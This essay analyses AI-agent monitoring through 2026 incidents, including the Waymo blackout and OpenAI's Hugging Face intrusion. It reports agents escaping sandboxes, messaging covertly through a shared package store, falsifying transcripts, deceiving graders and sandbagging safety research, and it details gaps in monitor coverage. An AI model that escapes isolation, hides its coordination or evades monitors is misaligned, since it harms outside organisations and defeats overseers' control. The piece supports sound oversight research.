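Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both described these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but there were only 829 cars, which stopped about twice each on average. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. After more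 than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, which SFCTA puts at 63 or more.

A simple queue shows how a centre can cope for hours and then suddenly fall behind. Imagine ten remote workers who each need 30 seconds per request, so that together they can answer 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, there is hardly any wait. At 30 a minute, the backlog grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and the last one will wait another 15 minutes. Demand has only doubled, but the wait has gone from seconds to a quarter of an hour. (The numbers are invented, since Waymo doesn't disclose its own.)

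A shared pool of workers is efficient when cars need help at different times for unrelated reasons, because a quiet hour in one city makes up for a busy one in another. In the power cut, a single cause led many cars to request confirmation at once. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) partly supports him, since it reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and although they had worked in smaller power cuts, it had not updated them as its fleet grew.

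The surge of requests also slowed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency services when they most needed it. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the city's dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, and at least one call took 53 minutes to reach a representative. A state law that applies from July 2026 requires a human to answer within 30 seconds. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires.

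Waymo took about 55 minutes from the start of the surge to suspend its service. Messages between a car and a remote worker normally take a fraction of a second, so the centre was receiving the requests almost as soon as the cars sent them. But someone also had to notice the increase and decide that it justified a suspension. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as having a blackout, so that the cars there ask for confirmation less often.

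It is harder to judge whether the centre would cope with another surge. In March 2026, Waymo's representatives told city supervisors that the company could add remote workers to meet demand, but they couldn't say how many it had added. They also declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic. The CPUC had asked Waymo how long the stops lasted, but the January filing gave no durations. The commission's staff later requested more information on rider safety during operational disruptions, which Waymo supplied on 15 May, according to CPUC (2026).

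### The argument for centralising

The argument for storing telemetry centrally is that some faults are visible only across many sessions, that only a central store lets anyone examine those sessions together, and that someone who sees such a fault will act on it. Some of these claims have stronger evidence than others.

Some faults can't be found in a single session, such as a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%. OpenAI's later review of the reasoning in a training run examined how often agents communicated with one another without authorisation. The overall rate stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind rose sharply as training continued, and no single transcript could have shown that trend. Similarly, Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford University, noted that some robotaxis in the power cut were blocking others. Clearing them might mean moving particular cars first, which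 is difficult if remote workers deal with each car separately.

Looking across sessions doesn't always require storing them centrally, however. Suppose each of the retail group's 50 shops handles 200 sessions a day and 1% contain a fault. A shop then averages two faulty sessions a day, or four if the fault rate doubles. But even at the normal rate, a shop has four or more on about one day in seven, so its staff might not notice the change. Across the group, the expected number rises from 100 to 200, while the usual daily variation is only about ten either way. The centre could detect this if each shop sent it a daily count of faulty sessions, without holding the 10,000 conversations. Waymo's new alert also works by counting, since a sudden increase in requests is visible without a recording of each junction.

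Counts require every shop to know in advance what to count and to count it in the same way. If refund agents started leaving messages for one another in a shared database, no shop would be counting them. Investigators would need transcripts to discover this, and might need transcripts from several shops to understand it. One compromise is for each shop to keep its own transcripts for a fixed period and let the centre request them when the counts look odd. This would give the centre most of what it needs for known faults, but new kinds of fault might go unnoticed until the transcripts had been deleted.

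The weakest claim is that seeing a fault leads to action. OpenAI's staff saw the June alert, investigated it and let the run continue. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged training tasks that a model could cheat on or that didn't work properly, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so the flawed tasks stayed in training for longer. Seeing a fault did lead to action when Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity test transcripts on 23 July 2026. It found signs that its models might have reached the internet and stopped all such tests the same day. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the delay came from not reviewing the transcripts sooner. A central store can shorten that kind of delay, but it doesn't prevent reviewers from misjudging the evidence.

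Unclear ownership makes inaction more likely. Infosecurity Magazine reports on a 2026 survey of 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff by Splunk, a software vendor owned by Cisco. Of these staff, 38% said their organisation had no clearly defined ownership of AI monitoring, and 42% said their main difficulty was that a different team was responsible for it. Both companies benefit from the conclusion that monitoring is too fragmented, since Splunk sells monitoring software and Cisco's president used the survey to recommend common data platforms. The survey also recorded opinions and did not measure how well anyone's monitoring works.

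If the survey is roughly right, a centre might not solve the problem. It could give one team a clear duty to read the alerts, which would help the 38%. But the people who know what a refund agent should do would still work in the shops, and for them monitoring would now be another team's responsibility, which is what the 42% were complaining about. The retail group could let the centre suspend an agent immediately and leave the shop to decide whether the agent's behaviour was wrong and when to restart it.

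A centre also creates the risk that one mistake will affect every deployment. Suppose any monitor has a 10% chance of being unable to detect a certain fault. Across ten sites, an average of one will miss the fault, whether the sites share a monitor or choose their own independently. But the chance that all ten will miss it is 10% with a shared monitor, compared with one in ten billion with independent ones. In practice, separate sites may buy similar monitors built on the same few language models, so their failures wouldn't be fully independent. A centre could reduce the risk by running a second monitor from a different developer on some of the traffic, and by letting sites keep simple rules of their own, such as a fixed limit on refunds.

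Collecting full transcripts also reduces privacy. OpenAI argues that its system limits human reading because people see only the sessions that the monitor flags. Most employees' conversations are therefore not read by a colleague, but the monitor still processes all the text. A central archive of complete transcripts from 50 shops would also attract thieves more than any one shop's records, and an employee with improper access could read far more. The retail group would avoid much of this risk if it collected counts from every shop and requested transcripts only for particular investigations.

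## How long known faults went undetected

Staff at OpenAI saw signs of the behaviour behind the Hugging Face intrusion in late May 2026, but the company didn't connect its agents to the intrusion until 20 July. Most of the delay came after someone had noticed signs of a problem. It is probably the best-documented delay for any AI system, because OpenAI has published dates for almost every step.

### Eight weeks at OpenAI

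During training and testing, OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and some of them later broke into Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent reaching the internet without permission and exchanging notes with other agents. The agents left these notes in a shared internal store of software packages. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff then advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the run.

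The agents used the store so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. The outage led to another alert on 5 July, and this time responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the store. The responders took it offline, and a rebuilt version was running within six hours of when they opened a security incident. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

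Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised a new alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Responders began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July, after the two companies compared their findings, OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably the intruders.

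The length of the delay depends on where one starts counting.

| Start | What happened | Days until 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes its first known file to the store | 91 |
| 26 May | Agents first reach the internet through the store, and a team notices around then | 55 |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | 23 |
| 5 July | Responders investigate the outage | 15 |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again after the repair | 12 |
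| 11 July | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face | 9 |

The detection delay depends on which event counts as the fault. For the intrusion itself it was nine days, although the alert that ended it was about OpenAI's own systems and nobody knew at first that it was connected to Hugging Face. For the unauthorised internet access it was close to zero, because the access began on 26 May and a team noticed it at about the same time. Almost all of the 55 days passed between noticing that behaviour and understanding what it could lead to. The 23-day figure starts from an alert, so it measures how long OpenAI took to understand the problem after detecting it. OpenAI could also truthfully say that it made the link the day after an alert.

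*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of the agents' use of the store to 8 May, based on a talk that OpenAI gave in early August. OpenAI's technical report, published later that month, dates the first file to 18 days earlier. Investigators often find an earlier start as they read more records, so the first published figure for a delay is likely to be too low.

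### The signals before the intrusion

According to Willison, OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model on 11 June, 16 days after agents first reached the internet through the store. The message board and the route to the internet both still existed, and OpenAI says the agents that set up a new message board on 8 July had trained during this period. If somebody had acted on the May observation and closed the message board then, the new model might never have learned to use it. OpenAI doesn't explain in its account what the team did with the observation.

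On 27 June the alert was correct, and the responders recognised that agents were using the store as a message board. But in a cybersecurity test, a model is supposed to break into software, so an agent doing so may have looked like part of the test. The decision to continue looks bad now, but judging how unreasonable it was at the time requires knowing how many similar alerts the same staff had correctly ignored.

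The outage in early July forced OpenAI to respond, and it treated the outage as a security problem. Its staff closed the routes the agents had used and reported the flaw to the software's maker. However, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board, which on-call staff had identified eight days earlier. The repair therefore changed the software but not the models' behaviour.

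Another possible signal came on 6 July, when the rebuilt store blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses, about 35 hours before agents succeeded. A fixed rule could have alerted staff to these blocked attempts. They would then have known, before the cybersecurity tests resumed, that agents were still trying to get out.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI explains that such behaviour doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. This seems at least partly right, since the evidence was split between teams. One saw agents behaving oddly, another saw suspicious network traffic, and a third saw a compromised server. OpenAI has since tightened its escalation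 rules.

### How many agents took part

The delay in July is harder to excuse because the agents were so active. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to examine what the agents had done. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

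Messages averaged more than 500 an hour for five days, all on a server that OpenAI ran. Over 50 agents had joined within a few hours of the first message. Activity peaked on 11 July, the day the attack began and eight days before OpenAI's next alert. Counting new entries in the store would probably have shown the change without any analysis of their content.

Wijk and colleagues warn that their figures are incomplete. Their data missed a small share of the activity, and there was so much text that they did much of the analysis with AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication, though the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. A somewhat different count wouldn't change the main point that hundreds of agents can misbehave together for days without an alert if no monitor is reading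 the right records.

### Would OpenAI's new monitor have caught it?

Some evidence supports OpenAI's claim that its expanded monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged staff more than a day before the breach.

Agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July. To page someone more than a day earlier, the monitor would have had to do so before 04:38 on 10 July. OpenAI dates the first message on the new board to 16:01 on 8 July, so the monitor would have had about 36 hours to detect the activity. If "initial activity" means the internet access on 8 July, the monitor would have had 52 hours, but OpenAI doesn't specify which event it means.

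Thirty-six hours is a long time for a monitor with so many agents to observe. Suppose it had only a 5% chance of flagging any one agent on the message board, and that these chances were independent. With 50 agents on the board, the chance of at least one alert would be

1 − 0.95^50 = 0.92

or 92%. The agents also tended to write down what they were doing. OpenAI found that its models were highly explicit in their reasoning when they tried to deceive the program that graded them. In early experiments, it ran its Auto-review system on some of the runs from the incident, and the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

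The 92% figure would not hold if the monitor's misses had a common cause. A monitor that did not flag aggressive behaviour because the task was a cybersecurity test would miss it in all 50 agents. Sources also differ on whether agents tampered with the records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, while OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read.

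A bigger problem is that the deployed monitor may have benefited from hindsight. When OpenAI reviewed old runs after the incident, it used what it had learned to improve its methods for finding this type of behaviour. If that knowledge also went into the monitor, its success on the July runs is weak evidence of how well it would detect a new kind of fault. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. The tests launched tens of thousands of agents, and many honest attempts to solve a hacking exercise contain alarming text, so there could have been many false alerts.

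Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have checked the claim. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and their work didn't cover its planned improvements. A fair check seems feasible, since the transcripts still exist. OpenAI could run the monitor on all the test runs from June and July, including harmless ones, and publish the time of the first severe alert and the number of false alerts. METR could then repeat the test on runs from a different incident that the monitor's developers hadn't seen.

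ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to let METR assess the monitoring of the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. The assessment may show how well the monitor works now, which is more useful to know than what it would have done in July.

OpenAI is probably right that its monitor would have raised an alert in time, but after the June decision it is much less clear that staff would have stopped the tests.

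### Anthropic's search of old test runs

After OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the intrusion on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the search, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. By the next day, Anthropic had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

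Anthropic gives only the month, so the longest delay was between 85 and 114 days. The search that ended it took about a day. The models had been working in an environment run by Irregular, a company that designs cybersecurity tests. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew about the connection until the review, so nobody had a reason to look for its effects.

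Evidence of the problem was often written in the transcripts. Four of the runs affected the same organisation, and in all four the model eventually identified the system as real in its written reasoning. A monitor reading those runs as they happened could have noticed this. Anthropic says that real-time monitoring of the logs, or a more thorough review of transcripts, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

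The faults were very rare, however, with the three incidents involving only six runs, or one in every 23,500 that Anthropic reviewed. A random 1% sample of the runs would have had only a 6% chance of including any of the six, and even a 10% sample would have missed them all more than half the time. The sampling that Anthropic had relied on does little to detect faults this rare, unless reviewers can choose the riskiest runs in advance.

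An outside monitor caught part of one incident, in which a model published a harmful package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. PyPI's systems acted much faster than Anthropic, but they could not detect that the package came from a test of an AI model.

Anthropic notified the three affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach hadn't detected the activity either. Without Anthropic's search, these incidents might still be unknown. Anthropic searched because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident, which OpenAI had discovered partly through Hugging Face's disclosure. Eight days after Hugging Face published its account, Anthropic had found faults of its own dating back to April. Disclosure by one company seems to have shortened another's delay more than any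 monitor did, although Anthropic could find its past incidents only because it had kept the transcripts.

### The Medicare portal and Meta's internal agent

In June 2026, reportedly on the 18th, an AI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, including non-public files. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) says that no personal medical information is believed to have been exposed. The agent's operator reportedly learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

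On those dates, detection took between 44 and 74 days, depending on which day in August the operator found the problem. The government learned of it 84 days after it began, 10 to 40 days after the operator knew. The agent was also doing an ordinary task, collecting statistics, which gives people less reason to watch it than a hacking test like the one in the Hugging Face case, where somebody might reasonably expect trouble. To catch the problem, a monitor would have had to know which pages of the portal were public, or notice that the agent had got past a restriction.

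Meta's case was much shorter. In March 2026, one of its internal agents exposed sensitive company and user data to employees who weren't authorised to see it. The exposure lasted two hours and triggered a major internal security alert, according to Claw Times, which credits The Information and The Guardian. If the alert led staff to end the exposure, the fault was detected in less than two hours.

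The faults were of different kinds, so the comparison does not show that Meta's monitoring was better. At Meta, data suddenly became visible to the wrong employees, so many people could notice and report it, and everything happened inside one company. When an agent reads a file on somebody else's server, the only sign its operator can see is in the agent's own records.

### Disclosures since September 2026

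Most of the later cases come from OpenAI, which began publishing reports under a new disclosure framework in September. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first batch. A month later, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. If those months passed before discovery, the monitoring failed, but if they passed afterward, the company knew and kept quiet while it investigated.

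A case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November was only a few weeks old. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that an agent had written scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. OpenAI may have become faster at finding faults, but one recent case isn't enough to tell.

Manifold Security, which sells security software for AI agents, has compiled a list of 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives a median of 70 days from the agent's first action to the company's disclosure.

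The 70-day median measures time to disclosure. A company can't disclose a fault before it knows about it, so if each company disclosed its own incident, the median detection delay was at most 70 days and could have been far shorter. The ledger also shows that outsiders get little information, since companies fully explained the root cause in only 24% of the incidents and named the exact model and version in 12%.

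Companies' own estimates of detection time are shorter. Help Net Security reports on a survey of 600 chief information security officers by Trellix, a security vendor. The officers said it takes about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. Most of them include AI agents in that category. But 63% said they couldn't see well enough how employees use AI tools. The seven-hour estimate covers only the incidents they know about, and people caused most of those.

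### Slow losses of quality

A public service can also get worse without an agent doing anything forbidden. Millions of people could notice the decline, but each of them sees only a few conversations.

Anthropic's post-mortem of September 2025 describes three infrastructure bugs that reduced the quality of Claude's answers during August and early September. The first began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of one model's requests to servers configured for a different type of request. A routine change on 29 August made this more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of that model's requests. The other two bugs started in late August, and one sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

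Users noticed the decline in quality before Anthropic did. In early August, the company couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual level of complaints, and it began investigating only after reports increased later in the month. Its tests hadn't shown the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still finishes the task. The bugs also caused different symptoms on different platforms, which made the reports look inconsistent, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in question.

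If a quarter of the requests misrouted by the first bug got a bad answer as a result, the share of bad answers across the model's traffic would have risen by only 0.2 percentage points, which helps to explain the delay. This is the same as the rise from 1% to 1.2% in the earlier example, where a CUSUM monitor designed for a change that small took about a week to detect it with 10,000 sessions a day. Claude has far more sessions, so a monitor could in principle detect the change much sooner, but only with a reliable way to tell which answers were bad.

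People noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy within days because it affected so many conversations. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the update made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, users complained publicly over the weekend, and the company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results from its standard tests and from trials with a small number of users. None of the tests it used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. The trials may have hidden the problem, since people tend to like flattery in a single answer and only tire of it later.

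According to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI's researchers noticed in 2026 that the company's GPT-6 Astra model was doing worse work on some safety research. OpenAI's misalignment monitors hadn't flagged the problem in most of the sessions.

In each of these cases, people compared the answers with what they had come to expect from the service, while the tests checked them against a fixed list of requirements. Complaints are slow and noisy, but they can reveal faults that nobody has written a test for. Counting them by model version and platform would make them a better signal.

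### Comparing the cases

The table uses each company's own dates where it has published them.

| Case | Onset | First signal | Recognition | Who or what found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 26 May 2026 for internet access, 11 July for the intrusion | Staff observation, around 26 May | 20 July | Hugging Face first; then OpenAI, after an alert and contact with Hugging Face |
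| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | April 2026 for the earliest | OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July | 24 July | A search of old transcripts |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 (reported) | Unclear | August (reported) | Unclear |
| Meta's internal agent | March 2026 | Internal security alert | Probably within two hours | Unclear |
| Claude's quality bugs | 5 August 2025 for the first | User complaints in August | Late August to early September | Users |
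| ChatGPT's sycophancy | 25 April 2025 | Testers' doubts before release | By 28 April | Users |

A company that has skilled staff and reads a lot of telemetry can still take weeks or months to notice a serious fault, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in these cases. The problem can also continue after an alert.

These six cases can't establish a typical delay, because the sample is small and the companies largely decided what to publish. OpenAI used to treat misaligned behaviour mainly as a research topic and wrote it up in papers and in documents about its models. After reports that its agents had written to several websites, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

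The unpublished cases may outnumber the published ones. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face intrusion was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI's September and October batches contained ten incidents in total. The state's count may include events that OpenAI would consider trivial, but if even half of it holds up, conclusions drawn from the published cases could be badly wrong.

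In the two best-documented cases, OpenAI and Anthropic each had records of the behaviour long before they understood it. A table like this one would never include a fault that left no record, or whose record the company deleted on schedule, though such a fault could have lasted just as long. The two cases could therefore exaggerate how much companies would gain by reading their logs sooner.

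## What the logs do not cover

How many faults leave no record, or a record that nobody reads, depends on an operator's coverage, which is the share of a system's activity that it both records and examines:

coverage = activity recorded and examined ÷ all activity in a stated whole

A coverage figure means little without a stated denominator, because an operator can raise the figure by leaving unmonitored systems out of the denominator.

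### Choosing the denominator

A monitor's coverage can differ greatly depending on whether it is counted in sessions or in steps. Suppose that in one day the online shop's agents handle 990 chats of 10 steps each and 10 stock-checking jobs of 1,000 steps each. If the monitor reads every chat and skips the stock-checking jobs, it covers 99% of sessions but only about 50% of steps.

The choice of systems matters even more. OpenAI's figure of more than 99.9% counted only internal coding traffic and left out the research workloads where the July incident arose. If coding had made up half of all agent activity and OpenAI had monitored nothing else, the same monitoring would have covered about 50% of the whole. (The half is invented.)

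*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) gives an outside estimate of OpenAI's coverage. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks inside the company, with access to its code and the monitor's settings, and interviewed about a dozen staff. They assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July. The table compares their estimates with OpenAI's own figure.

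| Share | Denominator | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|
| More than 99.9% | Internal coding traffic, March 2026 | Monitored, according to OpenAI |
| 99.2% | Internal Codex traffic from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 | Eligible for monitoring |
| 75% to 94% | All internal agent traffic from those models through one main interface | Eligible for monitoring |
| About 90% | Eligible Codex traffic, May to July 2026 | Left after one known gap |

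*METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) explains that "eligible" traffic is traffic OpenAI intended to reach a monitor. Errors and bugs could still keep some of it from reaching one. The known gap came from compaction, in which an agent condenses its memory to make room for more work. The monitor skipped these events. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this left about 10% of eligible Codex traffic unmonitored. OpenAI's staff had noticed the problem before the researchers arrived and fixed it during their visit.

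Roughly 11% of Codex traffic may have gone unexamined (99.2% × 90% is about 89% examined), compared with the 0.1% of coding traffic that OpenAI reported in March. The two figures cover different months and perhaps slightly different traffic, so the difference doesn't prove that the March figure was wrong. The 90% is also rough, because OpenAI hadn't logged the data needed to calculate it.

The wider estimate of 75% to 94% may be too high. It leaves out agents on an internal research service, because METR couldn't find out how much traffic the service handled, even though it could read OpenAI's code. If that service carried a fifth as much traffic as the rest and OpenAI monitored none of it, the range would fall to between 63% and 78%.

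Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI has since extended its monitoring, which now covers all reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations of its frontier models, along with internal use of Codex. This would close the gap behind the July incident. It is less clear whether the monitoring covers OpenAI's other internal agents, which produced some of the traffic behind the 75% to 94% estimate.

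Anthropic's figures need the same care because they cover only its most-used internal platform. About 30,000 agents work there at once, and a monitor checks all their actions before they run, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The actions counted as "examined" also received very different amounts of attention. In August 2026, the monitor checked more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or some 21,000 in the month. A second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards, and about 50 high-priority cases a week reached a person.

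### Where activity goes missing

Some activity is never recorded. If one of the shop's employees downloads an open-weight model and runs it on her laptop, the developer receives nothing, and the shop may have only a network record of the download. Local set-ups like hers are part of the small gap in OpenAI's coding coverage that IT Brief UK described. They can be a tiny share of traffic and still carry a lot of risk, since a single agent on a laptop can damage a customer database that its user can access.

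Recording everything is also harder when many agents work on separate machines. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant. Investigators may have the logs of two agents and still be unable to tell which acted first.

Other activity is recorded, but nobody examines it. Anthropic had transcripts of its April incidents for about three months before it searched them. OpenAI's monitor ran only when an agent handed control back to its user, so an unfinished run could count as eligible for monitoring yet go unchecked for hours.

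A monitor can also miss a fault that spans several sessions, even if it reads every one. In May 2026, an agent at OpenAI left a note in a shared store to request a file that its task required. On its own, the note looks like a clumsy attempt to finish the task. It mattered because agents in other runs found such notes and left their own, and by July agents were using login details that agents in separate tests had found. A service with 10,000 sessions a day has about 50 million possible pairs of sessions, so no monitor can compare them all in detail. A monitor can instead group the sessions that involved the same file, account or outside address, and examine each group.

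Grouping works only if the records show which agent did what. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same login for the shared store, so the login alone couldn't separate one agent's activity from another's. A separate login for each run would have made the pattern easier to trace.

When logs are deleted after a set period, more of the evidence is lost the longer a fault goes undetected. If Anthropic had kept transcripts for only 90 days, a search on 23 July would have found nothing from before 24 April and might have missed the earliest incident. With transcripts kept for only 30 days, the search would have missed every run from April and May. Help Net Security points out that Hugging Face was able to reconstruct about 17,600 of the intruding agents' actions because it still had the logs.

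Some customers' data can't be searched later because the developer has agreed not to keep it. The developer can still check the text as it passes through, and those checks may cover every known fault. But if it learns in July what a new kind of fault looks like, it can't look for that fault in those customers' sessions from April.

In other cases, another organisation holds the record. During the July intrusion, OpenAI's agents stored files in an account on an outside company's service, and OpenAI identified the account only when it investigated. Anthropic's tests ran in a partner's environment, and Anthropic acknowledged that both companies could have examined the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Such arrangements make it easy for each company to assume that the other is monitoring.

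Finally, logs can miss effects outside the operator's systems. One of the 15 systems that ran the harmful package from Anthropic's test belonged to a security company that the model hadn't known about. The model's transcript could show that it had published the package, but not everything that then happened on other people's machines. An operator can examine every action its agents take and still know very little about the consequences.

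### Multiplying the losses

Coverage is only part of what determines how many faults an operator catches, because the monitor also has to recognise the fault and somebody has to act on the alert. Suppose 95% of faults leave a record and the monitor examines 90% of those. It flags 80% of the faults it examines, and staff act on 90% of the correct alerts. The share of faults caught is then

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.616

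or about 62%. Out of 1,000 faults, 950 leave a record. The monitor examines 855 and flags 684, and staff act on about 616. The operator misses more than a third of its faults even though no stage performs worse than 80%. Perfect recording would raise the total only to 65%, while perfect recall would raise it to 77%, so this operator should improve its monitor before it buys more storage.

The calculation is exact if each percentage is a share of the faults that reached that stage. Operators rarely know those percentages. What they can usually measure is the share of all activity that they record, and using that number in the formula assumes that faults are equally common in recorded and unrecorded activity. Without this assumption,

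share of faults recorded = c ÷ (c + k(1 − c))

where c is the share of activity recorded and k is how many times more common faults are in unrecorded activity. The table uses c = 95% and leaves the other three stages unchanged.

| k | Faults recorded | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 64% |
| 1 | 95% | 62% |
| 10 | 66% | 42% |
| 100 | 16% | 10% |

An operator that concentrates its recording on its riskiest systems catches only two percentage points more of its faults than the simple calculation predicts. If it leaves those systems out, it may catch 10% of its faults while believing that it catches 62%.

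Some evidence suggests that faults concentrate where records are thin. In experiments after the July incident, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during a hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when they used the instructions and software of its released products. Its research runs had used a lighter set-up and received less monitoring, so the runs with the weakest safeguards also had the weakest records. The hundredfold difference comes from a hacking test and shouldn't be applied to ordinary office work, but assuming no difference seems too optimistic for any company that treats experiments more casually than products.

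The later stages may depend on one another as well. An overloaded service may drop some monitoring requests. Misbehaving agents can be unusually busy, as they were when they brought down OpenAI's package store in early July, so the dropped requests could come disproportionately from the sessions that most need monitoring. The overall loss at OpenAI was probably small, since Bot Mutiny reports that the monitor seemed to fail on less than 0.2% of requests. But that figure averages over quiet and busy periods, and the rate could have been much higher during the busy ones.

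Operators are more likely to catch some of these faults if they recur. If an operator has an independent 62% chance of catching each occurrence, it will catch at least one of three about 94% of the time. Repetition doesn't help when the fault is on a laptop that sends no telemetry, because the operator receives no data about any occurrence.

### Chain of thought as a record

Most telemetry comes from software outside the model, which can log a tool call or a network connection regardless of what the model writes about it. The chain of thought comes from the model itself. It can be the most informative part of a trace, but it is not guaranteed to be accurate or complete.

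Written reasoning is mainly useful for distinguishing cases that look alike from outside. In Anthropic's three incidents, each model attacked a real organisation's systems, and the written reasoning suggested why in a way that the tool calls alone could not. One model recognised that its target was real and continued. Another considered that its action would be a real attack if the internet connection was real, then convinced itself that everything was simulated. A third concluded that the target was real and stopped. A company might respond to the first case by changing the model's training, and to the second by giving clearer instructions about the environment.

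The second case also shows that a model's reasoning can be wrong. The model took the date on the systems it reached, 2026, as proof that they were staged, but the date was correct. A monitor that relied on this reasoning might have classified the attack as a harmless exercise. Checking the reasoning against the network records could have shown that the connections led to the public internet.

A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, questions contained hints to their answers, and models that used the hints often didn't mention them in their reasoning. A monitor would see a plausible argument for the answer and no sign of the hint. The tests used older models and artificial questions, so they don't measure how often deployed agents do this today, but they do show that an innocent explanation in the chain of thought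 isn't enough to establish that an action was harmless.

Training can make the record less complete, since a model penalised for writing about a forbidden plan may learn to leave the plan out of its text, much as a model trained against a classifier may learn to evade it. Rao and colleagues quote a prediction that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", such as a slightly less capable model or higher running costs, to keep agents' behaviour monitorable. They also quote a warning that models could appear cooperative while monitored and pursue other aims when detection is unlikely.

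The evidence from July is more encouraging, since the agents were very explicit when they planned to deceive the programs that graded them. But these cases may not be typical. OpenAI searched for them partly by reading the agents' reasoning, so it was less likely to find an agent that deceived a grader without writing about it.

It makes sense to investigate when a passage in the chain of thought is alarming, but to treat a reassuring passage as only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. OpenAI's expanded system first uses probes of the model's internal activity, then has other models review its reasoning and tool use. Probes make mistakes too, but they may still give a signal when the model hasn't written down what it is doing.

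### Why operators leave gaps

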